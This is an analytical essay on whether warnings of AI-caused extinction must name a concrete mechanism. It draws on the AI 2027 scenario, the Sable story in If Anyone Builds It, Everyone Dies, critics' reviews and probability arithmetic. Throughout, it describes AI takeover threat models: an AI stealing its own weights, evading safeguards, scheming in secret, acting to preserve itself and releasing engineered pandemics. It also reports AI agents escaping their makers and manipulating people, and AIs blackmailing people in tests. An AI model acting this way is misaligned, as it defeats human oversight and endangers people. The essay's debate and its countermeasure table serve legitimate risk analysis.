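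The complaint in *For FAI* is more awkward for Yudkowsky, because its author was already convinced that a superhuman AI could take control of the Earth. The post compares building nanotechnology to making any Lego structure you like by shaking a bin of bricks blindfolded. The author was nervous about showing colleagues material on AI risk, and would have dismissed the whole movement as "soft science fiction" if the nanobot example had come first.

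*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* includes a debate about whether this reaction is reasonable. Suppose Alice says that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. An engineer shows that the boilers are fine, and Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could still be right, but her listeners should be a little less worried than before. Somebody objected that the real theory was that a saboteur was on board, and that the boilers were only one thing he might attack. The reply was that if the people who believed in the saboteur had offered their ten clearest ways to sink the ship and none of them worked, that would surely be evidence against their theory. One failure should therefore be slight evidence against it.

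How much it should count depends on what else the listener believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that nanotechnology would let a hostile superintelligence kill everyone. She also has some estimate of the chance that at least one other route would work, and she treats the two as independent. If she then learns that nanotechnology is impossible, her estimate that the AI could do it changes as follows:

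| Chance that some other route works | Before | After ruling out nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99% |

A listener in the top row has no other reason to think that an AI could kill everyone, so she is right to reject the claim along with the example. Many real listeners are close to that position because they have heard one short interview with one example in it. A listener in the bottom row would be wrong to reject the claim along with the example. Titotal's findings show that one approach to nanotechnology stalled and that the problem is very hard, but they don't rule nanotechnology out.

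The table leaves out what the failed example suggests about the speaker's judgment. Someone whose best example turns out to be wrong may have misjudged the others too, so a listener who was relying on that judgment should also lower her estimate for the other routes. Kokotajlo thinks this effect is tiny. He says people in the nineteenth century couldn't have explained how to build most twentieth-century inventions, though they could have predicted some of them, such as heavier-than-air flight. An amateur's wrong guess about how to make nanotechnology is therefore very little evidence about what superintelligences could make.

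Yudkowsky offered nanotechnology as a lower bound, the minimum that a listener could rely on even if everything else he imagined was wrong. So he can't easily defend it as only an amateur's attempt, though that would be a good defence of a guess.

### More familiar examples

Engineered disease is much easier to believe than nanotechnology, because everybody already knows that diseases kill and listeners don't have to accept any new physics. One person who informally tried both examples on fewer than ten sceptics said that a pandemic in which the AI keeps a few people alive to maintain its hardware seemed more convincing and "less sci-fi".

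When the uncle at dinner brings up quarantines, his niece can't answer him properly without creating an information hazard. If she used nanotechnology as her example, she could answer all his questions without helping anyone hurt people, but he would probably believe her less with each answer.

Yudkowsky also worries that pandemics make people think of film plots in which the heroes find a cure and hunt down the AI. The person who had tried both examples answered that most people know winning in a film doesn't mean winning in real life. In that person's experience, fewer were willing to accept anything that sounded like Drexler's nanotechnology.

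A speaker can avoid some of this by choosing a path that is closed to attackers for a more ordinary reason. In one online discussion, a participant imagined a rogue AI taking control, all at once, of the robots that a society depends on in its homes and factories. No terrorist can copy that today because the robots aren't in place yet. The scenario requires no strange physics, and the robots could also maintain the AI's computers. But people would have to build the robots first, which would give them more time to notice that something is wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't think that today's robots, controlled by a moderately intelligent AI, could rebuild a collapsed economy.

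*For FAI* uses even older methods as examples, such as manipulating people, rigging elections and killing enemies. Every dictator already knows about these, so describing them in general terms reveals nothing new. But they only explain how an AI might gain power, not why everyone would then die.

The RAND team's scenario, in which an AI uses industrial greenhouse gases to make the Earth uninhabitable, may be the closest thing to a compromise. A chemist can calculate how much gas that would take, and an attacker who read the calculation would still need an enormous chemical industry and a way to keep it secret. The team couldn't explain how an AI would get those either.

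## Publishing a full scenario, and how critics used it

An author giving a short example can skip the steps they can't explain. That is harder in a full scenario, because each event has to lead to the next and readers tend to notice when one doesn't. Experts can also check the individual steps. An engineer can judge whether robots could build factories as fast as the scenario says, and a security specialist can judge whether a program could copy itself out of a company unnoticed. Writing the scenario forces its author to think about these problems too. The salesman who described the burglary minute by minute showed that detail alone is no evidence of knowledge, but a detailed story would be good evidence if several locksmiths had tried and failed to find fault with it.

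People who fear extinction published two well-known scenarios in 2025, and critics made heavy use of both.

### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, released *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* conceded that predicting such events was close to impossible, but compared the exercise to the American military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan. The forecasters said that working through the whole sequence made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. Definite predictions would also let everyone see, years later, who had been right.

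The story has two endings, and humanity survives in one. In the other, an AI that people have come to trust covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels and finds humanity in the way. In mid-2030 it kills most people within hours, using biological weapons it has quietly spread through major cities. Drones then hunt down the survivors in bunkers and on submarines.

This answers the "how" question much more fully than most accounts do, with a motive, a weapon and a date. It covers people in remote places, whom the RAND team found hardest to reach, and the factories let the AI keep running once nobody is left to maintain it. But by 2030 the AI has more or less won already. It has cured most diseases and ended poverty, and people seem to have solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intended. An AI with that much trust and that many factories could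 probably kill everyone in several other ways, so a sceptic would do better to ask how it got them. That partly answers Kaveh's complaint that the scenario covers the killing too quickly.

The dates have given people something to check. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that Kokotajlo had moved fully autonomous AI research to the early 2030s and superintelligence to around 2034, because events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". In November 2026 the group brought its forecast forward again. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the group's consensus is now that an AI able to match an employee of an AI lab will arrive in 2027 if things continue as they are.

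The authors had said they wanted people to hold them to definite predictions, and that means revising them in public, even if a forecaster who moves the date twice can look unreliable. But all of these revisions concern what AIs will be able to do. Nobody can yet check whether such an AI would turn on people or whether its attack would work, and by the time anyone could, it would be too late to learn much from the answer.

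### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. Its middle three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Kraus (2025) summarises the plot for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Sable gets round its safeguards and steals its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, so it can run a copy nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space.

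The story uses an engineered disease, which most people find believable, then moves on to nanotechnology, which many don't. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier called the tiny machines as strong as diamond a "Yudkowsky classic".

The book presents its "One Extinction Scenario" as one way events could go, not as a prediction. Its authors' best guess is that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", and they compare us to the Aztecs facing guns. Transformer's *Book Review* praises their explanation of this point highly, though it criticizes much else in the book. If the authors are right, any scenario a human could write is probably wrong.

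Yudkowsky and Soares don't stand behind the details of the Sable scenario, so a critic who finds a hole in the plot hasn't refuted anything they believe. By the same reasoning, a plot without holes would earn them only modest credit, because it would show only that one path exists, much as the nanotechnology example was supposed to. Kokotajlo and his co-authors took a bigger risk by publishing dates they meant.

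*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) calls the book an instant bestseller and lists admirers as different as the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. In January, Congressman Brad Sherman held the book up in the chambers of Congress. Collier reports that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended it to general readers, though both were much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would die.

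*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is a favourable response from a reader with a background in social science and national security who had hardly thought about the subject before. It calls the book "genuinely pleasant to read". The reviewer at first thought extinction was far-fetched and suspected that AI executives talked about it to make their products sound impressive. That suspicion was hard to keep up, since Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop those companies from building their most valuable product. The reviewer ended up less sceptical, but unsure whether AI threatened human survival.

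### Readers who still found it vague

Some people read a book with three chapters about how AI kills everyone and still complained that it was vague. One had looked forward to a clear account of why experts were so worried, and instead found "a completely abstract argument". This reader had wanted the book to explain how an AI could actually kill everyone, and acknowledged that it did. But the reader still wanted an account of how companies build today's AIs, how that process would produce a hostile one, and why current safety research would fail to prevent it.

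Those are fair things to want, but they concern an AI's goals rather than the "how" question, so no amount of detail about Sable's plague would have supplied them.

Transformer's reviewer made a similar complaint, accepting that a superintelligence might have strange goals but not seeing why those goals would necessarily lead to our extermination, given that people keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. The commenter added that a 233-page book can't cover everything and that the online supplement goes into far more depth.

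In *The end is nigh*, published in the Spectator, Ball (2025) thought the book had skipped an essential part of its case. He said it explained well how current AIs work and then reasoned that a much more advanced one could easily kill us, without explaining how anyone would get to such an AI or "why safeguards would inevitably fail". The story shows Sable defeating its safeguards, but a single scenario can't show that every AI would defeat every safeguard. That would take a general argument.

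### Readers who called it science fiction

Ball also called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and worse geopolitics. He said the parables that open its chapters had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". Transformer's reviewer thought the "fantasy-novel flourishes" made the authors sound less competent, which is a serious problem for people who want governments to back a ban with the threat of bombing data centres.

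Taken literally, this complaint is about the book's genre and doesn't dispute any step of the story. Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry whom Wennerberg quotes, uses the label differently. He calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound powerful and distracts from more ordinary harms. That claim is about motives, and it fits an AI company's chief executive much better than Yudkowsky.

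Ball comes closer to a real objection when he describes a pattern in the parables, in which sceptics scoff at a wiser and more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. In fiction the author decides who is right and whether the guards look up at the wrong moment, so a plan can seem workable in a story without the story being evidence that it would work.

Kraus found several such moments in Sable's story. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, and hundreds of companies adopt it just as carelessly. No country has meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers, and a horrific plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus thought these assumptions were unrealistic in 2025 and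 would be much less plausible by the time anyone had an AI that capable.

Part of that can now be checked. AI has since managed a comparable feat by solving one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics, as Walsh conceded. Companies do test their models and some governments do regulate them, much as Kraus expected, but that doesn't show whether the tests and laws are good enough.

### What the story was good for

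Kraus also went through the obstacles Sable faces in the story and asked how to make each one harder to get past, which nobody could have done with a bare assertion that a superintelligence would find a way.

| What Sable does | What could make it harder |
|---|---|
| Thinks in a new language that its makers can't follow | Researchers treat this as a warning sign and act on it |
| Steals a copy of its own weights | AI companies tighten their security |
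| Starts a pandemic | Biological laboratories tighten theirs |
| Schemes in secret while people give it work | Cheap, fast AIs constantly review its memories, outputs and emails |

Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that a superintelligence blocked on one path would take another. That reply is weaker here than usual, because Sable takes most of these steps before it becomes a superintelligence. If it fails at the second step, it may never reach the point where nobody can stop it. An official who complained that the warning gave her nothing to do could start with this table, even if she rejected the rest of the book.

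### Readers who faulted the argument

Collier does not dispute that superintelligent AI is dangerous, and says that parts of the story sound plausible. She objects that the story assumes a fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly from below human ability to far above it at most mental tasks. Sable's rise depends on this assumption, but she counted two sentences about it in the introduction and found no defence of it anywhere.

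The speed matters because it determines what people should do. Even *AI 2027*, Collier says, predicts that several competing AIs will grow more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years, which would give people plenty of chances to catch them. If so, studying and monitoring today's AIs is worthwhile. If instead one AI leaps ahead of everybody, there may be no second chance, and the book's proposal for international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most powerful 2024 chips makes more sense.

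Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of Collier's essay that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier didn't believe him, and the story gives her some support. Unlike an argument, a story has to put events in order and indicate roughly how long they take, so this one showed readers an assumption that he and Soares had mostly left unstated in the rest of the book.

The semi-outsider review used Sable in the same way. The first part of the book had persuaded the reviewer that training gives AIs strange desires that nobody can predict. But in the second part, Sable has a very predictable desire to survive. The reviewer asked why an AI that could easily end up indifferent to our survival wouldn't be indifferent to its own.

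MIRI's usual answer is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. The reviewer couldn't find an argument for this in the book, and also asked the harder question of why Sable protects its weights and why all its copies work together. Weights seemed to the reviewer rather like DNA. Few people would agree to be killed and replaced by a clone, and identical twins don't automatically cooperate. I don't think this is fatal to the story, because copies that all want the same outcome have a reason to cooperate even if none of them cares which one survives. But copies with the same weights may not want the same outcome, since they can behave differently under different instructions.

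The reviewer's other objections concern an AI with many goals, the kind the book predicts. The reviewer would happily see every mosquito in the back yard dead, is far more intelligent than they are, and knows which chemicals would kill them, but doesn't spray because that would also kill butterflies and fireflies. An AI with competing goals might likewise leave us alone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even one goal the AI can never fully satisfy would make it want all the matter and energy it could get. The reviewer answers that a millionaire will gladly accept another $20 but won't walk the streets all night to earn it.

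Finally, the reviewer noticed that Sable starts out strong enough to win. A somewhat weaker AI that was desperate to stop its makers from changing its weights would have to strike early and would quite likely lose, which would at least give everyone a warning.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on X. Pinker had been sceptical of extinction scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Alexander was tired of hearing his own side called paranoid and preposterous.

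Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He denied ever insulting Alexander personally but stood by his view that most of the scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. That example is easy to attack because it is a thought experiment about what happens when an AI pursues a badly chosen goal, and nobody offers it as a forecast.

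In October, Alexander (2026) published *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He admitted that he would really have enjoyed getting Pinker on a stage, reading Pinker's own words aloud and asking "Really? *Really?*" after every sentence. He then addressed Pinker's arguments in turn. Pinker first argues that these scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow into omniscience. He thinks any intelligence is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

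Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the machines will pass us. He said his argument didn't need to be more philosophically complicated than that. He also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had disagreed about whether later models would overcome GPT-3's failures. GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could, and a more recent OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

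Alexander clearly makes the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. But he was defending the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence, and half of Pinker's point was about what intelligence can accomplish without slow experiments. That half applies directly to a scenario in which an AI fills the icecaps with factories within months. The Understanding AI reviewer had raised much the same doubt about biology.

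Pinker's next contribution, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens by quoting the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, with its biological weapons, drones and hunted submarine crews. He put the quotation under the heading "Really? Really?", repeating Alexander's earlier question and applying it to Alexander's own scenario. Pinker then describes the golden age that comes before the killing, in which the Dow Jones index passes one million, and compares the ending to Tom Lehrer's cheerful song about nuclear war, from which he took his title.

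Pinker was entitled to do this, because the authors had published the scenario as a serious forecast. He points out that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, and that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. Still, he places the year 2027, "about six weeks from now", so close to the word "doomsday" that a hurried reader could think the authors expect everyone to die that year. In the passage he quotes, everyone dies in mid-2030. The authors chose 2027 as the most likely year for AI to start improving itself with little human help.

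The ending is also the part of the scenario that sounds strangest by itself. A reader who has followed the story from the beginning knows why people trusted the AI and where its drones came from, but Pinker's readers read about the drones before any of that is explained. By publishing a scenario, Alexander and his co-authors gave sceptics far better material to quote than the thought experiment about a paperclip machine.

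*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) judges the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. She says Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. In her view they disagree only about the nature of the machine, so they probably weren't arguing about drones at all. Her first question to Alexander is "Smarter at what?" She also gives Pinker a point for calling Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points".

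### One year on

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and colleagues reviewed the year in *One Year Closer*. As the title suggests, they didn't think the danger had receded. The review is mostly about AIs escaping control. In May 2026, they write, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and soon got onto the internet. By July such agents were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that things had been much worse than the company had implied.

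One advantage of having written the Sable story is that readers could compare it with these events. An AI escaping its makers' control no longer looks like a convenient plot device. Kraus's complaint that people in the story are implausibly slow to notice also looks a little weaker, since the public didn't hear about a real escape for more than two months.

In other ways the year differed from the story. People did find out, and they knew that AIs were responsible. The agents revealed themselves long before they could have defeated anybody. That fits the gradual course Collier described. It also fits the middle period that the semi-outsider reviewer thought the book had left out, when an AI is strong enough to cause trouble but can still be defeated. The reviewer had also allowed that people might get such a warning, patch the immediate problem and carry on.

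The old complaints continued. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) appeared in the online publication Zeteo that September. Its editors billed the essay as an argument that "we aren't witnessing a sci-fi story", and the next day they published a sceptical one by Marx. In October, Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported in Fortune that Soares had stopped saving for retirement and thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. Soares had published a full story of how humanity might end a year earlier, but he was now in the news for how likely he thought it was.

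### The next missing detail

Few of these critics complained that nobody had told them how people would die. They had enough detail for Ball to name the disease and Pinker to quote the date. Instead, they asked for specifics about the takeover and the AI's training and motives, including how it got past its safeguards, why it wanted to survive, how it became so capable so quickly, and what being smarter would let it do.

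Much of this is reasonable. If somebody says an AI would use an engineered disease, it is natural to ask how the AI would get into the laboratory, because the disease is no threat unless it does. The speed of progress also matters far more to the likelihood of extinction than the choice of weapon. Scenarios helped here, because Collier and the semi-outsider reviewer found their best objections by reading one closely.

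But critics can always ask for another detail. Yudkowsky and Soares could have added a chapter on how Sable got into the laboratory, and someone could then have asked about the lock on the door. A scenario can satisfy only a listener who has said which step they doubt. If the uncle at dinner had first told his niece that he didn't believe anyone could build such a machine, she could have skipped the disease and talked about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

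## Whether a missing mechanism is evidence against the claim

Most sceptics have yet to hear a mechanism they accept. That counts against the warning only if, supposing the warning is true, they would probably have heard one by now. Whether they would have depends partly on how many ways AI might be able to kill everyone, and on how good people are at finding them.

### Ten paths at 5 percent each

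People who warn of extinction rarely rest their case on one path. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) describes the idea that AI could quickly outperform people as having "a disjunctive character", meaning that speed alone might be enough, or mathematical ability alone, and so on. Many people reason the same way about how AI would kill everyone.

If there were ten independent paths to extinction, each with a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten fail would be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one works. A critic who correctly judged each path unlikely would still be badly wrong to feel safe.

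But as commenters on Hanania's website pointed out, the paths may share an obstacle. If all ten need the AI to run power stations without people, and there is a 5 percent chance of that, the chance that any of them works can't exceed 5 percent.

Most real lists fall somewhere between these extremes. If s is the chance that the AI overcomes the shared obstacle, and q is the chance that a given path then works, the chance that at least one of n paths works is

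s × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

Each path in this table has the same 5 percent chance of working overall:

| Chance of overcoming the shared obstacle (s) | Chance that each path then works (q) | At least one of 10 works | At least one of 100 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 19% | 20% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Adding ninety paths makes extinction almost certain in the top row but leaves its probability unchanged in the bottom row. How much an eleventh path raises the risk therefore depends on whether it avoids whatever would stop the other ten.

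Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, it was carrying two flight recorders, each with an underwater sound beacon, and both beacons apparently failed. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, estimated that a beacon had an 80 percent chance of surviving such a crash, and that a ship passing close enough would detect a working one 90 percent of the time. If the beacons survived or broke independently, the ship had a 92 percent chance of detecting at least one. If anything that broke one would also break the other, the chance was 72 percent, the same as with a single beacon.

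The RAND team drew up four requirements that an AI would have to meet on every route to extinction the team studied. MIRI would drop the requirement that the AI wants extinction, since it expects people to die as a side effect. People who put the chance of extinction very high usually think a superintelligence would meet the other three without much trouble. If they are right, a long list of paths is alarming. Someone who doubts that an AI could keep itself running without people has no reason to be alarmed by that list. Proving that nanobots are impossible, or that plagues are easy to engineer, would resolve very little of their disagreement.

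Sceptics can make the same mistake about what protects us. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways for humanity to survive. Science might stall before AI becomes extremely powerful, people might ban the research, powerful AIs might have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the AIs whose goals do. Everyone dies only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that everyone dies is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent.

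Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, thinks this estimate is too low. People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AIs, which works only if someone has managed to give the overseeing AIs good goals. If AIs turn out to have bad goals, many of the methods for detecting and disabling them would therefore fail too. Grossi supposes that half of them would, which cuts the chance of successful oversight from 50 percent to 25 percent and raises the chance of doom to 9.4 percent. Having four protections is therefore less reassuring to a sceptic if the failure of one would disable others.

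### When a search finds nothing

Andrew Ng asked people worried about AI how it could cause human extinction, as he had promised to do. He described their answers in *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. Some said a bad actor could use AI to make a bioweapon, and others said an AI could wipe us out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. Ng found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific".

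Ng had done a small search for a workable path and found none. How much he should have learned from that depends on how likely his search was to find a path if one existed.

If a listener starts out 50 percent confident that a workable path exists, then out of 200 equally likely worlds, 100 have a path and 100 don't. If people find an existing path 30 percent of the time, they find nothing in 70 of the worlds with a path and in all 100 without one, so a failed search lowers the listener's confidence to 70 out of 170, or 41 percent. If people find an existing path 90 percent of the time, they miss it in only 10 worlds, and a failed search lowers the listener's confidence to 10 out of 110, or 9 percent.

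In general, somebody who starts at probability p, and thinks people would find an existing path with probability d, should end up at

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Someone who started at 90 percent would fall to 86 percent if d were 30 percent, and to 47 percent if d were 90 percent. Both sides could accept this formula, but they disagree about the value of d.

A sceptic can argue that d is high. People die from lack of air, food, water or a bearable temperature, or because something injures or infects them, and governments have been studying ways to kill huge numbers of people since at least the 1940s. If there were a practical way to kill everyone, somebody would surely have noticed. Those who fear superintelligence reply, as Yudkowsky did with his air conditioner example, that people can't list methods that depend on science they don't have.

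People have also searched for a mechanism less than one might think. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that people who discuss a sudden loss of control tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios. They mostly want to halt development before anyone builds such an AI, so they have little need to detail what it would do afterward. Only three people did the RAND study, and its gas route was at least a partial find. Others may have found a path and kept it secret. All of this makes d lower for the public than it would be for someone who had read everything.

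More failed searches would add evidence, but perhaps not much. If ten teams each had a 30 percent chance of finding an existing path, and their chances were independent, ten failures would lower the listener's confidence that a path exists from 50 percent to under 3 percent. If every team missed it for the same reason, such as not knowing some piece of science, ten failures would be no more informative than one, and the listener's confidence should stay at 41 percent.

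The search for Flight 447 went wrong in much this way. Ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing, although they thoroughly covered the area where the wreck lay. More passes wouldn't have helped, because the beacons weren't working. After two years of failure, French investigators asked Stone and colleagues to map where the wreck was likely to be. Stone's team doubted the beacons, so they also drew a version that assumed both had broken, and the wreck was in one of its likelier areas. A sonar search found it in a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that nobody would have found the aircraft if the searchers had assumed that an area they had already covered must be empty.

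People who expect a superintelligence to find some way we missed could fairly cite this search. But everyone knew the aircraft was within 40 nautical miles of its last reported position, so each empty patch of seabed made the aircraft more likely to be in the others. Nobody knows whether a workable path to extinction exists. When an idea fails, the remaining ideas become relatively more likely, but so does the possibility that there is no such path.

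Both effects appear when the listener splits her 50 percent in two. She thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a path that uses familiar technology, and a 25 percent chance that the only path depends on science nobody knows yet. Experts would find a familiar path 90 percent of the time if one existed, but could never find an unfamiliar one. If they find nothing, her estimate should fall to 3 percent for a familiar path and rise to 32 percent for an unfamiliar one. Her total drops from 50 percent to 35, and about nine-tenths of what remains rests on unknown science.

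Sceptics often treat it as an evasion when someone whose examples have failed appeals to technology that nobody has imagined. This arithmetic partly justifies the appeal, because probability should shift towards unimagined technology when the examples fail, but the total probability should also fall.

It also leaves open how much weight anyone should have given unknown science in the first place. Grossi raises a similar problem about unknown ways to survive. Adding one unimagined protection to the four, with a 50 percent chance of working, halves the chance of doom to about 3 percent. Adding four lowers it to 0.4 percent. Grossi sees no sensible basis for choosing a number, since we can't count possibilities that nobody has thought of. The same is true of unknown ways to die. If a superintelligence might have weapons we can't imagine, people (or the AIs helping them) might also have defences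 we can't imagine. Unknown possibilities are a good reason not to put the chance of extinction at zero, but they can't justify putting it at 90 percent.

We now have a little evidence about how much human experts miss. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December had always existed, but the specialists whose job was to look for them had not reported them. In mathematics, then, a failed human search can be weaker evidence that there is nothing to find than most people assumed. But a machine can search mathematics by thinking alone, while any path to extinction has to involve factories, weather and people at some point. The Understanding AI reviewer's doubts about slow experiments apply there.

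### Claims that were right without a good mechanism

Scientists have sometimes rejected a true claim while complaining that nobody could explain it. The two most popular examples are handwashing and continental drift, though neither story is quite as simple as it is usually told.

In the 1840s Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. In the one that trained midwives, 3 to 4 percent of the patients died, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*. Far more died in the other, where doctors and students attended mothers after dissecting corpses. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis tried changing women's birthing position, but just as many died. Then in 1847 his friend Jakob Kolletschka cut a finger during an autopsy and died, with symptoms much like the mothers'. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands. *A twenty-first century perspective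 on concepts of modern epidemiology* recounts that women whose doctors had performed autopsies were at greater risk, and that washing hands in chlorine sharply reduced it. Louis Pasteur did not grow the responsible bacterium from a patient's blood until about 30 years later.

Charles Meigs, an influential obstetrician, asked how a contagion could kill women who had just given birth and spare everyone else. That was a fair question about mechanism, though the case of Kolletschka, a man infected through a cut finger, already answered part of it. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* reports that colleagues also resisted because they preferred their own theories and because, if Semmelweis was right, they had been killing their patients. Semmelweis made things harder by refusing to publish. *Ignaz Semmelweis* reports that the friends who spread his idea left out that living patients could also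 be a source of infection, which gave critics an excuse to dismiss it.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed early in the twentieth century that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Most geologists did not accept this until the 1960s. Some writers quoted in Pellegrini (2019) attribute the delay to the lack of a convincing mechanism and the difficulty of testing the idea. In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes calls the usual story about the missing mechanism false, because geologists spent years debating possible mechanisms. The British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the continents that drag them along. Many of his colleagues thought he had found the cause, and scientists now broadly accept his account. But it didn't persuade American geologists, who thought Wegener had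 started with a theory and then looked for evidence, and whose account of how mountains stay up clashed with his theory.

Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* describes another explanation, from the historian Henry Frankel. He thinks geologists judged continental drift partly by the rocks where they worked, so the idea was more popular in some parts of the world than in others.

Wegener's mechanism was wrong. At a 1926 conference in New York, critics attacked his suggestion that the Earth's rotation or the pull of the tides might move continents, and Discover's *Continental Drift* describes that criticism as valid. But the critics were wrong about whether continents move. A confirmed prediction finally persuaded geologists that they do. If the sea floor was spreading while the Earth's magnetic field kept reversing, the rock on the ocean bottom should be magnetised in parallel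 stripes, and by 1966 researchers had confirmed that it was.

Oreskes's account of continental drift therefore gives both sceptics of AI risk and believers in it less support than the popular story does. Geologists had a good mechanism for decades and still disagreed, until a successful prediction settled the question within a few years.

### Catastrophes that came with a mechanism and never happened

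*The Jupiter Effect*, a 1974 bestseller by the astrophysicists John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann, gave a mechanism for the destruction of Los Angeles. In 1982 the planets would gather on one side of the Sun, and their pull would stir up its surface, making it throw out more particles. The particles would disturb the Earth's atmosphere, which would slightly change the speed at which the Earth spins, and the jolt would set off the San Andreas fault. The planets gathered in 1982 as predicted, but the earthquake did not happen.

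Gribbin and Plagemann could have answered "how exactly?" in full, but most of the links in their causal chain were weak. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step on the way to extinction by AI needs its own argument. Evidence that an AI can escape its makers' control, for instance, doesn't show that it could defeat attempts to stop it, or that nobody would survive.

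The biologist Paul Ehrlich had a much better mechanism. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because the population was outgrowing the food supply. The population was growing at a record rate, and many people were already hungry. There were terrible famines in that decade, but nothing on the scale he predicted, largely because farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more. Ehrlich's mechanism was sound but incomplete, because he underestimated how people would respond.

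These four cases show that a claim can be true even when no one can give a mechanism for it, and that a claim with a mechanism can be false. They can't show how often claims without a mechanism turn out to be true, because people remember Semmelweis for being right and have forgotten most of the cranks who couldn't explain their claims either.

A claim can rest on other evidence when its mechanism is unknown. Semmelweis had two clinics to compare and a treatment that worked. Wegener had matching coastlines, and strikingly similar fossils and rocks on opposite sides of an ocean. Both were trying to explain something that had already happened, so other people could examine the evidence without knowing the cause.

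The extinction claim has comparable evidence for its early steps. Researchers have watched AIs blackmail people in tests, and this year's escapes showed that an AI can get out of its makers' control. Barnett and colleagues would object that such behaviour falls well short of the evidence one expects from a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it is at least some evidence, and people can study it and argue about it.

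Nothing similar supports the later steps. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence that could be used to predict the winner, as chess ratings can, and no smaller extinction to compare with a larger one. Sienicki and Sienicki say that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. A mechanism would explain that, and there is no other evidence to substitute for one. A missing mechanism should therefore be stronger evidence against the prediction of extinction than it was against handwashing, where anyone could count the deaths. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that people may lose control of AI, because the evidence for that claim doesn't depend on knowing how anyone would die.

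### What would change minds

More debate probably won't settle this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger worked through each other's arguments at length, and neither camp changed its views much.

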